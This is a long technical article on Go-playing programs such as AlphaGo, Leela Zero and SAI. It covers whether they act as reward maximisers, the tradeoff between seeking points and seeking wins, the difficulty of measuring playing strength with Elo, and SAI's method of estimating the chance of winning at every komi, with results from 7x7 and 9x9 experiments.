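On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, people have argued over whether AlphaGo is a "consequentialist utility maximiser", meaning a system that predicts the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one with the best expected result. Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, describes a chess program that searches far ahead as a consequentialist over a narrow domain, so programs like AlphaGo would also count as consequentialists in its usage.

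faul sname (2023), in *Is AlphaGo actually a consequentialist utility maximizer?*, raised a puzzle about the original AlphaGo of 2016. Its value network and simulated games estimate consequences, but its policy network only recognises which moves are normal in a position. The post calls this part an "adaptation executor", meaning something that follows habits that worked in the past. Adding it made AlphaGo much stronger, which seems odd if calculating consequences is what makes the program good.

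One simple answer is that the habits save computation by directing the search to a few promising moves out of hundreds. A move can also be worth examining even if it usually fails. Most sacrifices fail, for example, but an occasional one decides the game.

Those who consider AlphaZero a maximiser add that its network's errors are temporary. With enough visits, the search would follow every line to the end of the game, where the rules determine the true result. On this view, the network only stores the results of earlier searches to avoid repeating them. The program also readily gives up stones when the search finds that this improves its chances of winning, so capturing is not a goal in itself.

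Sceptics reply that no real program has enough visits for this, so the search relies on a learned estimate that may track something that merely accompanied winning during training. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner agreed in the comments on his 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He would call a program reward-driven only if most of its optimisation came from the explicit search, and he noted that AlphaZero still played extremely well without it. The commenter he was answering took a middle position, arguing that AlphaGo-style programs combine a part that maximises reward directly with learned heuristics that guide it.

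AlphaGo Zero's ratings were high without search and much higher with it, which fits the middle position best. The ratings cannot show how much the network and the search each contributed, because the network learned its moves by copying earlier searches.

If a researcher changes the objective by altering only the value that the search averages, the policy still suggests moves that suited the old objective. A program set to seek points may then miss a high-scoring move because the search hardly looks at it. A small change in behaviour could therefore mean that the new objective makes little difference, or that the unchanged policy is limiting its effect.

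### Conflicting and incomplete objectives

A proxy is a measurable quantity that a program optimises in place of what its designers want. The score margin is a natural proxy for winning because a bigger lead is usually safer, but the two can conflict. Suppose one move wins by 1.5 points 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 1.5, for an average of +1.35. Another wins by 30.5 points 40 per cent of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5, for an average of +5.9. A search that averages margins chooses the second move, which lowers the chance of winning from 95 to 40 per cent. Morandin and colleagues gave this as a reason not to put the score directly into AlphaGo Zero's search.

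Rewarding only wins has a different weakness, because it leaves some choices undetermined. In one of the 7x7 positions that Morandin and colleagues constructed, White leads by 14.5 points including komi and wins with every possible move, even a pass. Only one move gives the largest victory, but a perfect win-maximiser would have no reason to prefer it. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) notes the same problem in chess and shogi, where a reward for winning gives no explicit incentive to win quickly.

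In such positions, thirteen strong 7x7 networks still chose the best move more than 90 per cent of the time, even when their search maximised only the chance of winning. This is probably because a network's estimate of that chance never quite reaches 100 per cent, so a larger lead still raises it slightly.

In principle, a designer could fix an incomplete objective without reducing the chance of winning by using points only to break ties between moves that certainly win. But the program only estimates the chance of winning, and its estimates for two moves are hardly ever exactly equal. The designer must therefore decide how much of that chance to risk for an extra point, so the goals of winning and scoring points may conflict.

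### Practical advantages

Go has exact rules, so the simulator has no errors for a program to exploit and no human has to judge the results. The programs are also easy to modify. Leela Zero stores a network as a text file and detects its size automatically, so users can switch to a larger or smaller one without changing the code. It can also convert ordinary game records into training data.

Networks saved during training can serve as opponents of different strengths. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) made two training runs on a 9x9 board, using two PCs with entry-level graphics cards, and ended with about 1,000 saved networks, from random players to superhuman ones. This let them test how a change of objective works against weak opponents as well as equal ones. They also published their game files, so others can check the moves behind the average results.

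Changing the number of search visits per move is a second way to vary a program's strength. Pasqualini and colleagues had the same network play a strong amateur, first with 400 visits per move and then with 20,000. A fault that persists at 20,000 visits is unlikely to be due only to too little search.

Repeating games also takes little compute. Morandin and colleagues found their 9x9 results too variable with 100 games per setting, so they switched to 400. For a 50% win rate, this cuts the standard error from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

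Margins are harder to measure than wins because most of these games end in resignation. To estimate the final score, the SAI team ran a search of 1,000 visits from the last position and took the median of the network's score estimates across the positions the search reached. In one example, the network's direct estimate was a loss by 1.97 points, the median was a loss by 2.59, and an expert put the true loss at 2.5. The expert also checked the method on 20 games, which is a small sample given that the estimates come from one of the team's own networks.

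### How much a smaller board saves

Morandin and colleagues estimated how much less computation a smaller board needs in their 7x7 work, and Pasqualini and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 9x9. For 9x9, the ratio of the board widths, ρ, is 9/19, or about 0.47. The number of points on the board scales as ρ², and so, roughly, do the number of legal moves and the length of a game. If the search needs to cover proportionally fewer moves over a proportionally shorter game, the number of visits scales as ρ² × ρ² = ρ⁴. The number of layers the network needs to connect one side of the board to the other scales as ρ.

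These factors multiply to ρ⁷, while both teams give a total of ρ⁹. The remaining ρ² presumably comes from the work in each layer, because the filters cover 81 points instead of 361.

| Quantity | Scales as | Saving from 19x19 to 9x9 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves per game | ρ² | 4.5 times |
| Visits per move | ρ⁴ | 19.9 times |
| Layers in the network | ρ | 2.1 times |
| Work per layer | ρ² | 4.5 times |
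| Total cost of a self-play game | ρ⁹ | about 830 times |

A game on the small board should therefore take roughly 800 times less computation. The weakest part of this estimate is the number of visits, which Morandin and colleagues say one may "naively infer". On 7x7, the formula reduces Leela Zero's 3,200 visits to about 60, but the team tried 40, 100 and 250 and found 250 much better. On 9x9, it gives about 160, but both SAI's first run and Leela Zero Score eventually used 850. With 850 visits, a game would take about 160 times less computation.

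The formula estimates the computation for one game, not the number of games in a run. SAI's first 9x9 run needed about 1.5 million games, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, so the reduction over a whole run may be larger than the per-game reduction. The 7x7 experiments support the general scale of the estimate. Morandin and colleagues expected training to take weeks instead of the several hundred years estimated for 19x19, and most runs took less than a week on three personal computers. Some of that speed came from using networks with only three residual blocks, fewer than the formula suggests.

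### Why strength is hard to measure

To learn how much playing strength a program loses under a new objective, researchers need a better measure than ratings from matches between successive networks, which are inflated. A user in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* noticed that Leela Zero's chart listed the same ELF OpenGo network twice, 882 points apart, a gap that implies the higher-rated player would win 99.4 per cent of games. DeepMind had anchored AlphaGo Zero's scale to other programs, according to a reply in the forum thread *How strong is leela zero actually?*, but Leela Zero's chart had no such anchor. Leela Chess Zero's *Where do I start?* says that ratings on its chart can't be compared even between its own training runs, because each run rates its first network at zero.

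In Leela Zero Score, gating matches inflated the rating of the last network in the test sample to 4,720. A rough calibration against SAI networks put that network at 2,950.

Some of this inflation comes from networks that pass the gating test by luck. Some also arises because strength is not always transitive, so A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. If each wins 75 per cent of its games against the network it beats, each promotion adds 191 Elo points, and a project that promotes C, then B, then A, then C again adds 573 points and ends with the network it started from. In their 7x7 runs of Leela Zero, Morandin and colleagues kept getting new networks that solidly beat the previous best, even after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks from different stages, they easily found circles of three or more networks, some with very large winning margins.

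They thought at first that this happened only on 7x7, but their later 9x9 networks also formed circles, more often as training went on. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) examines one such circle on the full board, among two versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One version of AlphaGo used only the value network and the other only the policy network.

| Pairing | First player's actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
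|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. No single number per player could predict all three correctly, because each player is the favourite against one opponent and the underdog against the other. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that researchers have found related patterns in Hex and StarCraft as well as Go.

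*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when strength is not transitive, players' long-run Elo ratings depend on how often each pair meets. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that adding near-copies of a player to a tournament can quickly make Elo's predictions worse, and self-play projects produce hundreds of near-copies. For such reasons, *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* uses win rates against a fixed opponent as its main measure and gives Elo only as a supplement.

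The best anchor would be a perfect player. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) uses MoHex, a program that plays the connection game Hex perfectly on boards up to 9x9. The Go researchers used panels of reference networks instead. For 7x7, Morandin and colleagues chose 15 networks of different strengths and had every candidate play 100 games against each. They combined the 15 win rates into one score with principal component analysis, which gave the most weight to results against the strongest opponents. The score agreed well with Elo ratings from full tournaments and took much less computing, but it was meaningful only to people who had the same panel.

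For 9x9 they returned to Elo, with a much denser set of matches. Every network played others from up to 12 generations before and after it, and many also played a panel of 16 networks or networks from the other run, for a total of about 13,000 pairings. The last networks of the second run still seemed overrated, possibly because they had mostly played weaker opponents.

A panel also has to be close in strength to the networks it is used to test. Pasqualini and colleagues first tried a panel that was too strong, and their best network lost every game to the panel's second-weakest member. A score of zero shows that a network is weaker but not by how much. They then chose four SAI networks with lower ratings. The last column below shows the Elo formula applied to each result separately.

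| Rating of SAI opponent | Win rate of Leela Zero Score | Rating this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.5% | 2,727 |
| 2,500 | 92.5% | 2,936 |
| 3,000 | 48.0% | 2,986 |
| 3,500 | 15.5% | 3,205 |

If Elo described these players well, the four implied ratings would be about equal, but they differ by almost 500 points. The first rating is imprecise because it depends on a handful of losses. The gap between the last two is too large to be due to chance, although the opponents' own ratings were only approximate. The team used these results to select 32 SAI networks rated from 683 to 3,501. They then ran 207 matches of 20 games against them, pairing networks of similar strength so that each result would be informative.

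## SAI: predicting the chance of winning at every komi (2018–2019)

In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained that the program maximises its probability of winning rather than its margin of victory, so it takes the path to victory that looks most certain. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017), this behaviour was not visible in the match against Lee Sedol because all those games ended in resignation.

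Hassabis's explanation covers only the points that a program gives up to make a win safer. A program trained only on wins and losses also gives up points for no gain when it is far ahead. Every reasonable move then wins, and its training doesn't reward a larger margin, so it plays suboptimal moves.

Morandin and colleagues list two related faults: such programs play badly in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and they cannot adapt to a different komi. Professionals often play with a komi of 6.5 points instead of 7.5. The two values rarely lead to different winners, but the difference mattered in a game that DeepZenGo lost to the leading professional Mi Yuting. Because DeepZenGo's value network assumed a komi of 7.5, one of its developers then suggested using 5.5 in the program's simulated games, so that the combined evaluation would behave roughly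 as if the komi were 6.5.

SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, is a fork of Leela Zero that addresses all three faults by predicting the chance of winning at every komi. Pascutto, Leela Zero's creator, co-authored the first SAI paper.

### Earlier attempts with a changing komi

Older Go programs that relied on simulated games had the same problem. Baudiš (2011) found that their play became unstable and unreasonable in positions with an extreme advantage or disadvantage. If a program wins nearly all its simulated games whatever it plays, the few losses give it little information about which move is better. He tested a remedy called dynamic komi, which adjusts the final score of each simulated game before the search records a win or a loss. A program that is far ahead then has to search for moves that would win a close game.

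*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes two main ways to choose the adjustment. One adds the average score of recent simulated games, or a fraction of it, to the komi. The other moves the komi a point at a time until the estimated win rate falls within a set range, such as 45 to 50 per cent. Both depend on simulated games that end in a position that can be scored. AlphaGo Zero does not simulate such games, and its value output estimates the chance of winning only at the komi used in training.

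Wu and colleagues therefore gave a value network 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They generated 30 million self-play games, played each one on until the owner of every point was settled, and used the final margin to label all 41 outputs. If Black finished 7 points ahead on the board, the game counted as a Black win at every komi below 7 and a loss at every komi above it.

The new network also predicted who would own each point, and the program using it won 67.6 per cent of games against one with an ordinary value network. In handicap games, dynamic komi raised the program's win rate from 50.0 to 57.2 per cent when it gave its opponent two stones, and from 10.8 to 18.4 per cent when it gave four.

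Morandin and colleagues called the results of this first attempt unclear, which seems harsh given those gains. They had a stronger objection to the labels. A player who is winning comfortably at one komi may give points away, so the final margin can be smaller than the lead she would have kept if every point had mattered. Scoring one game at 41 komi values is therefore reliable only if both players play for every point, and programs trained on wins do not. The SAI team wanted the label for each komi to come from a game played at that komi.

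### A curve with two parameters

For each position, SAI predicts a curve that relates the chance of winning to the points a player receives:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))).

Here x is the number of points given to the player to move. In the actual game, x equals the signed komi k, which is +7.5 if White is to move and −7.5 if Black is. Other values of x describe games with an imaginary bonus or penalty. For example, the chance of winning by more than n points is σ(k − n).

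The parameter α is the player's expected lead on the board before komi. At x = −α, the bonus cancels the lead and the formula gives 50 per cent. The expected final margin is α + k. The parameter β sets how steeply the curve rises, and so how certain the result is for a given lead.

Suppose Black is to move and expects to finish 10 points ahead on the board, so her lead after the 7.5-point komi is 2.5. If β is 1, as it might be late in the game, her chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^−2.5), or 92 per cent. If β is 0.1, the same lead gives her only a 56 per cent chance, because the remaining play could easily overturn it.

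Morandin and colleagues estimate that useful values of β run from about 0.01 to about 10. At the end of a game, when half a point decides the result, a β of 10 gives a player who leads by half a point a 99.3 per cent chance of winning. On an empty 19x19 board, even a very weak player could not lose with 361.5 points of komi in her favour, and a β of about 0.014 gives her the same 99.3 per cent chance.

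SAI's smooth curve cannot fit every position exactly. On a board with an odd number of points, area scoring normally produces an odd margin, so komi of 1.5 and 2.5 lead to the same winner. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the 41-output network had learned this and gave almost identical win rates for the two values, whereas SAI's formula always gives different ones. But SAI needs only one more output than Leela Zero and can estimate the win rate at any komi.

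### The double value output

SAI leaves the policy unchanged and replaces the single value output with two, α and β. The network produces a raw number β*, which the program converts to β = c × exp(β*) so that β is always positive. The constant c matters only at the start of training, when β would otherwise be near 1. That value implies far too much certainty about the result when players move at random.

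The loss function hardly changes. It still compares a predicted win rate with the game's result, but the prediction is now σ(k), computed from α, β and the game's komi. SAI never trains on a final score, so it learns both parameters indirectly from wins and losses, as Pasqualini and colleagues later noted.

This also explains why the designers did not give the komi to the network as an input. Each training example tests the win rate at only one komi, so a network with the komi as an input could output any α and β that gave the right win rate there, even if they were wrong for every other komi. Without that input, the network has to output one pair that fits every komi used in training.

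### Why one komi is not enough

A win rate at a single komi determines only the product β(α + k). Suppose Black wins 75 per cent of games from a certain kind of position when the komi is 7.5. Then β(α − 7.5) = ln 3, or about 1.1. Black could have a small but fairly reliable expected lead of 8.6 points, with β = 1, or a large but very uncertain one of 18.5 points, with β = 0.1.

Games from the same positions with a komi of 9.5 would separate the two. The first pair predicts that Black wins 29 per cent of them, and the second predicts 71 per cent. In general, if L₁ and L₂ are the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)), at signed komi k₁ and k₂, then

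β = (L₁ − L₂) / (k₁ − k₂) and α = L₁/β − k₁.

A single game gives only a win or a loss, so the network has to estimate the win rate by combining results from many similar positions. It can do this only if the training games cover a range of komi values.

Starting games from an empty board with a random komi provides some of that range. SAI draws the komi from the network's curve for the empty board, so a weak network gets widely spread values. As the network improves, its curve becomes steeper and the values cluster around the fair komi, at which perfect play would end in a draw. Forcing a wider spread would not help much, because a game between two strong players with a komi of 40 would be decided from the start, and its moves would be poor training data.

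### Branching games

To solve this, SAI starts some games from the middle of earlier ones. When a self-play game ends, the server goes through its positions and, with a small probability for each, starts a new game there with a different komi. It sets the new komi by rounding Black's expected lead on the board down to a whole number and adding 0.5. If the network estimates that Black leads by 20.3 points, the new komi is 20.5. A position that Black was almost certain to win at a komi of 7.5 is then close to even.

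The new game gives a second result for the same position at a very different komi, which the network needs to separate α from β. The large komi also suits the position, because Black built a large lead in ordinary play. Each branch skips the opening, so the data contains fewer near-identical opening positions.

Branching probably changes the policy as well. In the original game, Black could waste points and still win. In the branch, Black has to defend nearly all of them, so the search finds moves that keep points and the policy learns to copy those moves. Morandin and colleagues later suggested that experience from branched games explains some of SAI's strength in lopsided positions, but they had not tested this.

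### Making the search care about points

Training this way improves SAI's estimates but does not by itself make it play for more points. If its search averages σ(k), the chance of winning at the real komi, SAI has the same objective as Leela Zero. The designers therefore changed the value that the search averages, using two settings, λ and μ, with 0 ≤ μ ≤ λ ≤ 1. The 2018 paper had only λ, with μ in effect fixed at 0.

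Let s be the current position and p = σ_s(k) the estimated chance of winning from it. For θ equal to λ or μ, SAI first calculates a less extreme win rate,

p_θ = (1 − θ)p + θ/2.

It then finds the number of points x_θ that would give the current position this win rate. Solving σ_s(x_θ) = p_θ gives

x_θ = ln(p_θ / (1 − p_θ)) / β_s − α_s.

If θ is 0, this returns the real komi. If θ is 1, it returns −α_s, the bonus or penalty that makes the position even. For every later position r that the search reaches, SAI uses the average height of that position's curve between the two points:

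ν_r = (1 / (x_λ − x_μ)) ∫ σ_r(x) dx, from x_μ to x_λ.

If λ and μ are equal, the interval shrinks to one point and the value is σ_r(x_λ). When the opponent is to move at r, SAI converts the estimate to the current player's point of view. The program still chooses the most visited move. The integral has an exact formula, so it adds almost no computation.

Morandin and colleagues stress that the interval has to come from the current position and stay fixed during the search, so that all the averages are comparable. If each later position used its own interval, then with λ = μ = 1 every position would count as even and have a value of exactly one half, so the search could not distinguish between moves.

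### A worked example

Suppose a player leads by 20 points after komi and β is 1. One move keeps the whole lead, while another loses 5 points. The first gives a win rate of 1/(1 + e^−20) and the second 1/(1 + e^−15). Both are almost exactly 1, and they differ by about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

A search cannot use such a small difference in value. With 1,600 visits, a c_puct of 1 and a policy probability of 0.5 for each move, the exploration term U for each move is about 0.025 when they have equal visits, roughly 80,000 times the difference in value. The policy and the random errors in the network's estimates therefore determine which move the program plays.

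With λ = μ = 1, SAI subtracts 20 points from the player throughout the search. The move that keeps the lead now has a value of 0.5. The other leaves her 5 points short, with a value of 1/(1 + e^5), or 0.007, so the difference is 0.49. Other settings give intermediate treatments of the lead, assuming that β stays at 1:

| λ | μ | Lead used for the better move | Value of the better move | Value after losing 5 points | Difference |
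|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.5 | 0 | average over 1.1 to 20 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | average over 0 to 20 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.49 |

The largest difference in the table is at λ = μ = 0.5, where losing 5 points moves the player down most of the steep part of the curve, from 0.75 to 0.02. The difference is smaller at the most extreme setting, so raising λ and μ does not always increase the penalty for a given loss of points.

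Morandin and colleagues liken the original problem to "vanishing gradients", in which the training signal in a deep network becomes too small to use. The slope of the curve is β × σ(1 − σ), which for β = 1 is 0.25 at an even score and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a lead of 20. SAI compares moves on the steep part of the curve instead of the flat part.

### What the point-seeking agents risk

The agent with λ = μ = 1 does not maximise the average margin, although Morandin and colleagues call it a "greedy score-maximizing agent". The value it gives a position cannot exceed 1, so a huge win counts for little more than a comfortable one. The earlier example compared a wild move, with a 40 per cent chance of winning by 30.5 points, with a safe move, with a 95 per cent chance of winning by 1.5. A search that averages margins prefers the wild move. If the network puts the current lead at 1.5 points with β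 = 1, SAI at λ = μ = 1 values the safe move at 0.48 and the wild one at 0.40, so it chooses the safe one.

The program can still choose a move that makes it less likely to win from a good position. Suppose it is ahead by 3.5 points and β is again 1. A solid move keeps that lead. A risky move puts it 13.5 points ahead in 60 per cent of cases and 1.5 behind in the rest. An ordinary search values the solid move at 0.97 and the risky one at 0.67. With λ = μ = 1, the program subtracts 3.5 points from every outcome, so the solid move falls to 0.50 and the risky one to 0.60. It then plays the risky move, which lowers its estimated chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

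When a player is behind, the same settings add imaginary points, so the position looks better than it is. The designers intended this for handicap games. An ordinary program that is far behind estimates almost no chance of winning after any move and may try desperate moves that lose more points. With the added points, the search can favour moves that recover a few points at a time, which gives a weaker opponent longer to make mistakes. This is a disadvantage against a near-perfect opponent, because steady play will not close the gap. Morandin and colleagues expected any λ above 0 to weaken SAI somewhat against such opponents, whether it was ahead or behind.

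### What the 7x7 experiments found

The team first tested the method on 7x7, where the fair komi is known to be 9 points. The network never received this number, so it served as an independent check on the network's estimate of α for the empty board.

The first run did not use branching. Its networks learned to play as well as the 7x7 Leela Zero networks and estimated the win rate correctly, but their values of α and β were poor, and even the strongest networks failed to find the fair komi. The errors in the two parameters did not show up in playing strength because an ordinary search needs only the win rate calculated from them.

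With branching, the estimates converged sharply on 9, but the networks were now somewhat weaker and their progress often stalled. Branches at that stage came mainly from lopsided positions, because the probability of branching was 0.025 × [1 − 4w(1 − w)], where w is the estimated win rate. This probability was zero in an even position and approached 2.5 per cent in a decided one. The team studied lost games and found that the networks missed clever tactical moves and estimated α poorly in nearly even positions.

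Towards the end of the ninth run, they changed the probability to 2.5 per cent for every position. Strength improved almost immediately and reached Leela Zero's level. The improvement fits their diagnosis, but they made the change partway through a single run and had no parallel run without it for comparison.

The best networks from more than ten successful runs estimated the score of finished or nearly finished games to within about half a point, with β above 5. For the empty board, they gave an α of about 9 and a β above 2. Morandin and colleagues say the networks could win with 95 per cent confidence if given half a point more than the fair komi. But by their formula, that half point gives only a 73 per cent chance of winning when β is 2, and 95 per cent would require a β of about 5.9.

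The program went from random to nearly perfect play in about 250,000 games, or 7 million moves. Its opening moves matched the sequences that strong professionals had proposed as perfect, and networks larger than three blocks brought no improvement.

The estimates were less precise in positions with a tactical choice still to make. The team compared 76 strong SAI networks with 41 strong Leela Zero networks on three such positions. In one, White was 5 points behind on the board, and the average estimate was 5.7, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between networks. Many networks considered a familiar-looking move that loses two points. The average β was 0.89, which correctly indicated that α could be off by about a point.

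The hardest position contained a seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other's stones without losing its own. Black was 13 points ahead on the board, or 3.5 after the komi of 9.5, but a network that misjudged the seki could put the lead at 49 points or at only 5. The win rates from different Leela Zero networks were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, and a user with only one network could not tell that its figure was unreliable. SAI's estimates of the lead also varied widely, from 5 to 42 points with an average of 19.9, but the average β was only 0.115, so a user with one SAI network could tell that the position was unclear.

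That position also shows a limit of the formula. If a fight will end with Black either 5 or 49 points ahead, her true chance of winning is almost flat for komi between those values and drops sharply at each end. A single sigmoid has only one drop, so α has to fall somewhere in the middle and β has to be lower, and the curve no longer shows that there are two distinct outcomes.

The 7x7 board was too small to show how many points the point-seeking agents gained in whole games, and how many wins they lost. When the team replayed the ninth run's evaluation matches with λ = 0.5 instead of 0, the strength of most networks did not change, and only one group of weak networks became clearly worse. Morandin and colleagues attribute the small effect to the near absence of winning margins between good players on 7x7, which leaves little for a higher λ to gain or lose. In constructed positions where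 one side was winning but the final score was still open, a higher λ did make the best move more likely.

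## SAI on the 9x9 board: what aiming for points costs (2019–2020)

A 9x9 board allows larger wins and more damaging risks than a 7x7 board. People also play seriously on 9x9, so Morandin and colleagues could test SAI against professionals. They trained new networks for this board and then varied λ and μ. With both at 0, SAI maximises its chance of winning at the real komi. With both at 1, it treats the current position as even and plays for every point.

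### Two training runs

The first run started with a network of 4 residual blocks and 128 filters, using 100 visits per move. As progress stalled, the team raised the visits in steps to 850 and then enlarged the network to 8 blocks and 160 filters. The run lasted 690 generations, each with one network and about 2,000 self-play games. In total SAI played about 1.5 million games, or 70 million moves, and a third of the games branched from the middle of earlier ones.

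This run had no gating. Its strength swung widely between generations, with large drops followed by almost immediate recoveries. Morandin and colleagues suspected that the lack of gating was the cause.

The second run used a larger network from the start, with 12 blocks and 256 filters, and raised the visits from 25 to 400 over 300 generations. It also had a weak form of gating. The team saved ten networks during each round of training, matched them all against the previous network and promoted the best of the ten, even if it was no stronger than the previous network. This seemed to reduce the swings, but the team could not tell whether it helped the program learn. The program became somewhat weaker around generation 200, possibly because of a software upgrade.

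Some of the random moves in self-play are blunders. If Black is winning and then loses because of a random blunder, the result is misleading about the earlier positions. The team therefore discarded the positions before the last such blunder in each game.

SAI has slightly more built-in knowledge of Go than Leela Zero because its input includes some features computed from the position. For each of the last four positions, the network receives one plane for each player's stones, one for illegal moves and one for groups with a single liberty left. Leela Zero's network has to derive the last two from the stones. A seventeenth plane, filled with ones, shows where the board ends. No plane gives the colour to move, because SAI's estimates of the lead are supposed to hold at any komi. SAI's documentation describes the program as having "no human provided knowledge", but lists hard-coded ladder planes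 among its options.

Both runs trained almost entirely for wins. Using high values of the point-seeking settings λ and μ in self-play made the networks weaker, so the team mostly kept μ at 0 and λ at 0 or 0.1. The later experiments therefore changed what the search maximises but still used a policy trained on searches that aimed to win.

### A fair komi of 7

Both runs estimated Black's advantage on an empty board at 7 points, but the first run's final networks opened on the 4-4 point, near a corner, while the second run's opened on 5-5, the centre.

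Later analysis with KataGo strongly supports this result but does not prove it. KataGo Opening Books' *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries* describes large books of analysed openings, built with a network tuned for 9x9. These books put Black 7 points ahead under area scoring and 6 under Japanese rules. They also rate 4-4 and 5-5 as equally good first moves, which would explain how SAI's two runs could settle on different openings but the same komi. The books' makers expect them to contain some deep errors.

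If 7 is right, the usual komi of 7.5 gives White a win by half a point under perfect play. Margins on a 9x9 board are normally odd, so Black has to finish 9 points ahead on the board to win, two more than perfect play would give. This difference greatly favoured White in the experiments. When SAI's strong networks played themselves with ordinary settings, they won 69.2 per cent of games as White and 30.0 per cent as Black.

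### How the team tested the settings

The team divided its roughly 1,000 networks into 20 groups by Elo rating and chose three strong ones, S1, S2 and S3, from the top group. These came from different stages of training, so that the results would not depend on the quirks of one network. The team chose three weaker opponents, W1, W2 and W3, from the 14th, 8th and 4th groups from the bottom. Even W3, the weakest, was better than a strong amateur, but it was below professional level.

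Each strong network played 400 games per setting against each opponent, half with each colour and with 1,000 visits per move. It also played a copy of itself that kept the ordinary settings, so a fall in its win rate below the baseline measures how much seeking points weakens its play.

For games that ended in resignation, the margins are the median estimates described earlier, because a network's direct estimate was unstable when β was low. They apply to the position at resignation and exclude any points that either side would have won or lost by playing on.

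The reported margins are also averages over only the games the strong network won. A setting that won some games by 30 points and lost the others by 30 would still have a reported margin of 30 points, so each margin has to be read together with the win rate.

### What the extra points cost

The table shows averages over the three strong networks for six of the nine settings the team tried. Each win rate is based on 600 games.

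| λ, μ | Wins as White against itself | Wins as Black against itself | Wins as White against W3 | White's winning margin against W3 | Wins as Black against W3 | Black's winning margin against W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 30.0% | 97.2% | 7.5 | 97.2% | 17.4 |
| 0.5, 0 | 61.8% | 22.5% | 96.8% | 12.3 | 95.5% | 24.3 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 61.7% | 15.3% | 94.5% | 17.0 | 90.7% | 29.7 |
| 1, 0 | 57.3% | 11.5% | 96.5% | 16.6 | 89.7% | 27.2 |
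| 1, 0.5 | 50.8% | 0.5% | 85.2% | 28.9 | 70.2% | 28.0 |
| 1, 1 | 43.8% | 0.5% | 80.8% | 31.2 | 60.2% | 28.0 |

SAI won fewer games against an equal opponent when it aimed for points. At λ = μ = 1, its win rate fell from 69.2 to 43.8 per cent as White and from 30.0 to 0.5 per cent (three wins in 600 games) as Black. Its average over both colours was 22 per cent, a loss of roughly 220 Elo points. At the mildest setting, λ = 0.5 and μ = 0, it lost about 55 Elo points.

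Black probably suffers more because of the komi. At 7.5, Black starts half a point behind, and the λ = μ = 1 search adds imaginary points until the position looks even. The search then doesn't favor the risky moves Black needs to win, and steady play by both sides ends in a half-point win for White.

Aiming for points reduced the win rate much less against the weak network W3, at least for White. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, White's average winning margin rose from 7.5 to 16.6 points, while the win rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points. Setting λ = μ = 1 raised the margin by 23.7 points over the baseline, but the win rate fell from 97.2 to 80.8 per cent.

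For Black, the extreme settings did not even produce the largest margin. That came at λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, where Black won 90.7 per cent of games. At λ = μ = 1 the margin was slightly smaller and the win rate was 30 percentage points lower. Morandin and colleagues describe the loss of strength against W2 and W3 as "not so apparent, even for high values". This understates the effect on Black, whose losses against W3 rose from 3 to 40 per cent of games.

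How far the win rate falls depends heavily on the network. When each network played White against itself, the standard deviation of the win rate across the three strong networks was 13.5 percentage points at the baseline and 14.1 at λ = μ = 1. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 3 points over 200 games. Three networks are too few to predict how far a fourth network's win rate would fall. It is much more certain that stronger settings lower the win rate, because they did so for both colours and against all four opponents.

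The opponents also cannot be ranked consistently by difficulty. With ordinary settings, the strong networks won 90.2 per cent of games as White against W1 but only 70.5 per cent against W2, which had a much lower rating. As Black, they did better against W2, winning 93.2 per cent of games compared with 50.0 per cent against W1. An opening may suit one opponent and not another, so results from a single pairing can be misleading.

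### Seeking points only when ahead

Much of the drop in win rate comes from using the point-seeking search in bad positions, where it tends to reduce the losing margin instead of trying to win. The team therefore tried using it only when SAI's estimated chance of winning was above a threshold of 50 or 70 per cent, with the ordinary search used otherwise. The table shows the win rate and average winning margin for λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, the strongest setting they tested in this way.

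| Games | Never on | Always on | On above 50% | On above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White against itself | 69.2%, 8.9 | 50.8%, 16.5 | 52.5%, 22.4 | 60.0%, 17.4 |
| Black against itself | 30.0%, 11.2 | 0.5%, too few wins | 26.8%, 15.9 | 28.7%, 17.0 |
| White against W3 | 97.2%, 7.5 | 85.2%, 28.9 | 90.7%, 36.2 | 89.2%, 31.7 |
| Black against W3 | 97.2%, 17.4 | 70.2%, 28.0 | 91.3%, 41.0 | 89.3%, 39.9 |

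Against itself, Black recovered nearly all it had lost, because the ordinary search took over whenever Black was behind. Against W3, Black won more games and by larger margins with the 50 per cent threshold than with the point-seeking search on throughout.

White recovered less with the 50 per cent threshold. At a komi of 7.5, White is slightly ahead before the first move, so the point-seeking search is probably on from the start. In one game against a professional, SAI estimated White's initial chance of winning at about 62 per cent. A threshold of 70 per cent keeps the ordinary search running until White has a clear lead, and it restored about half of the lost wins.

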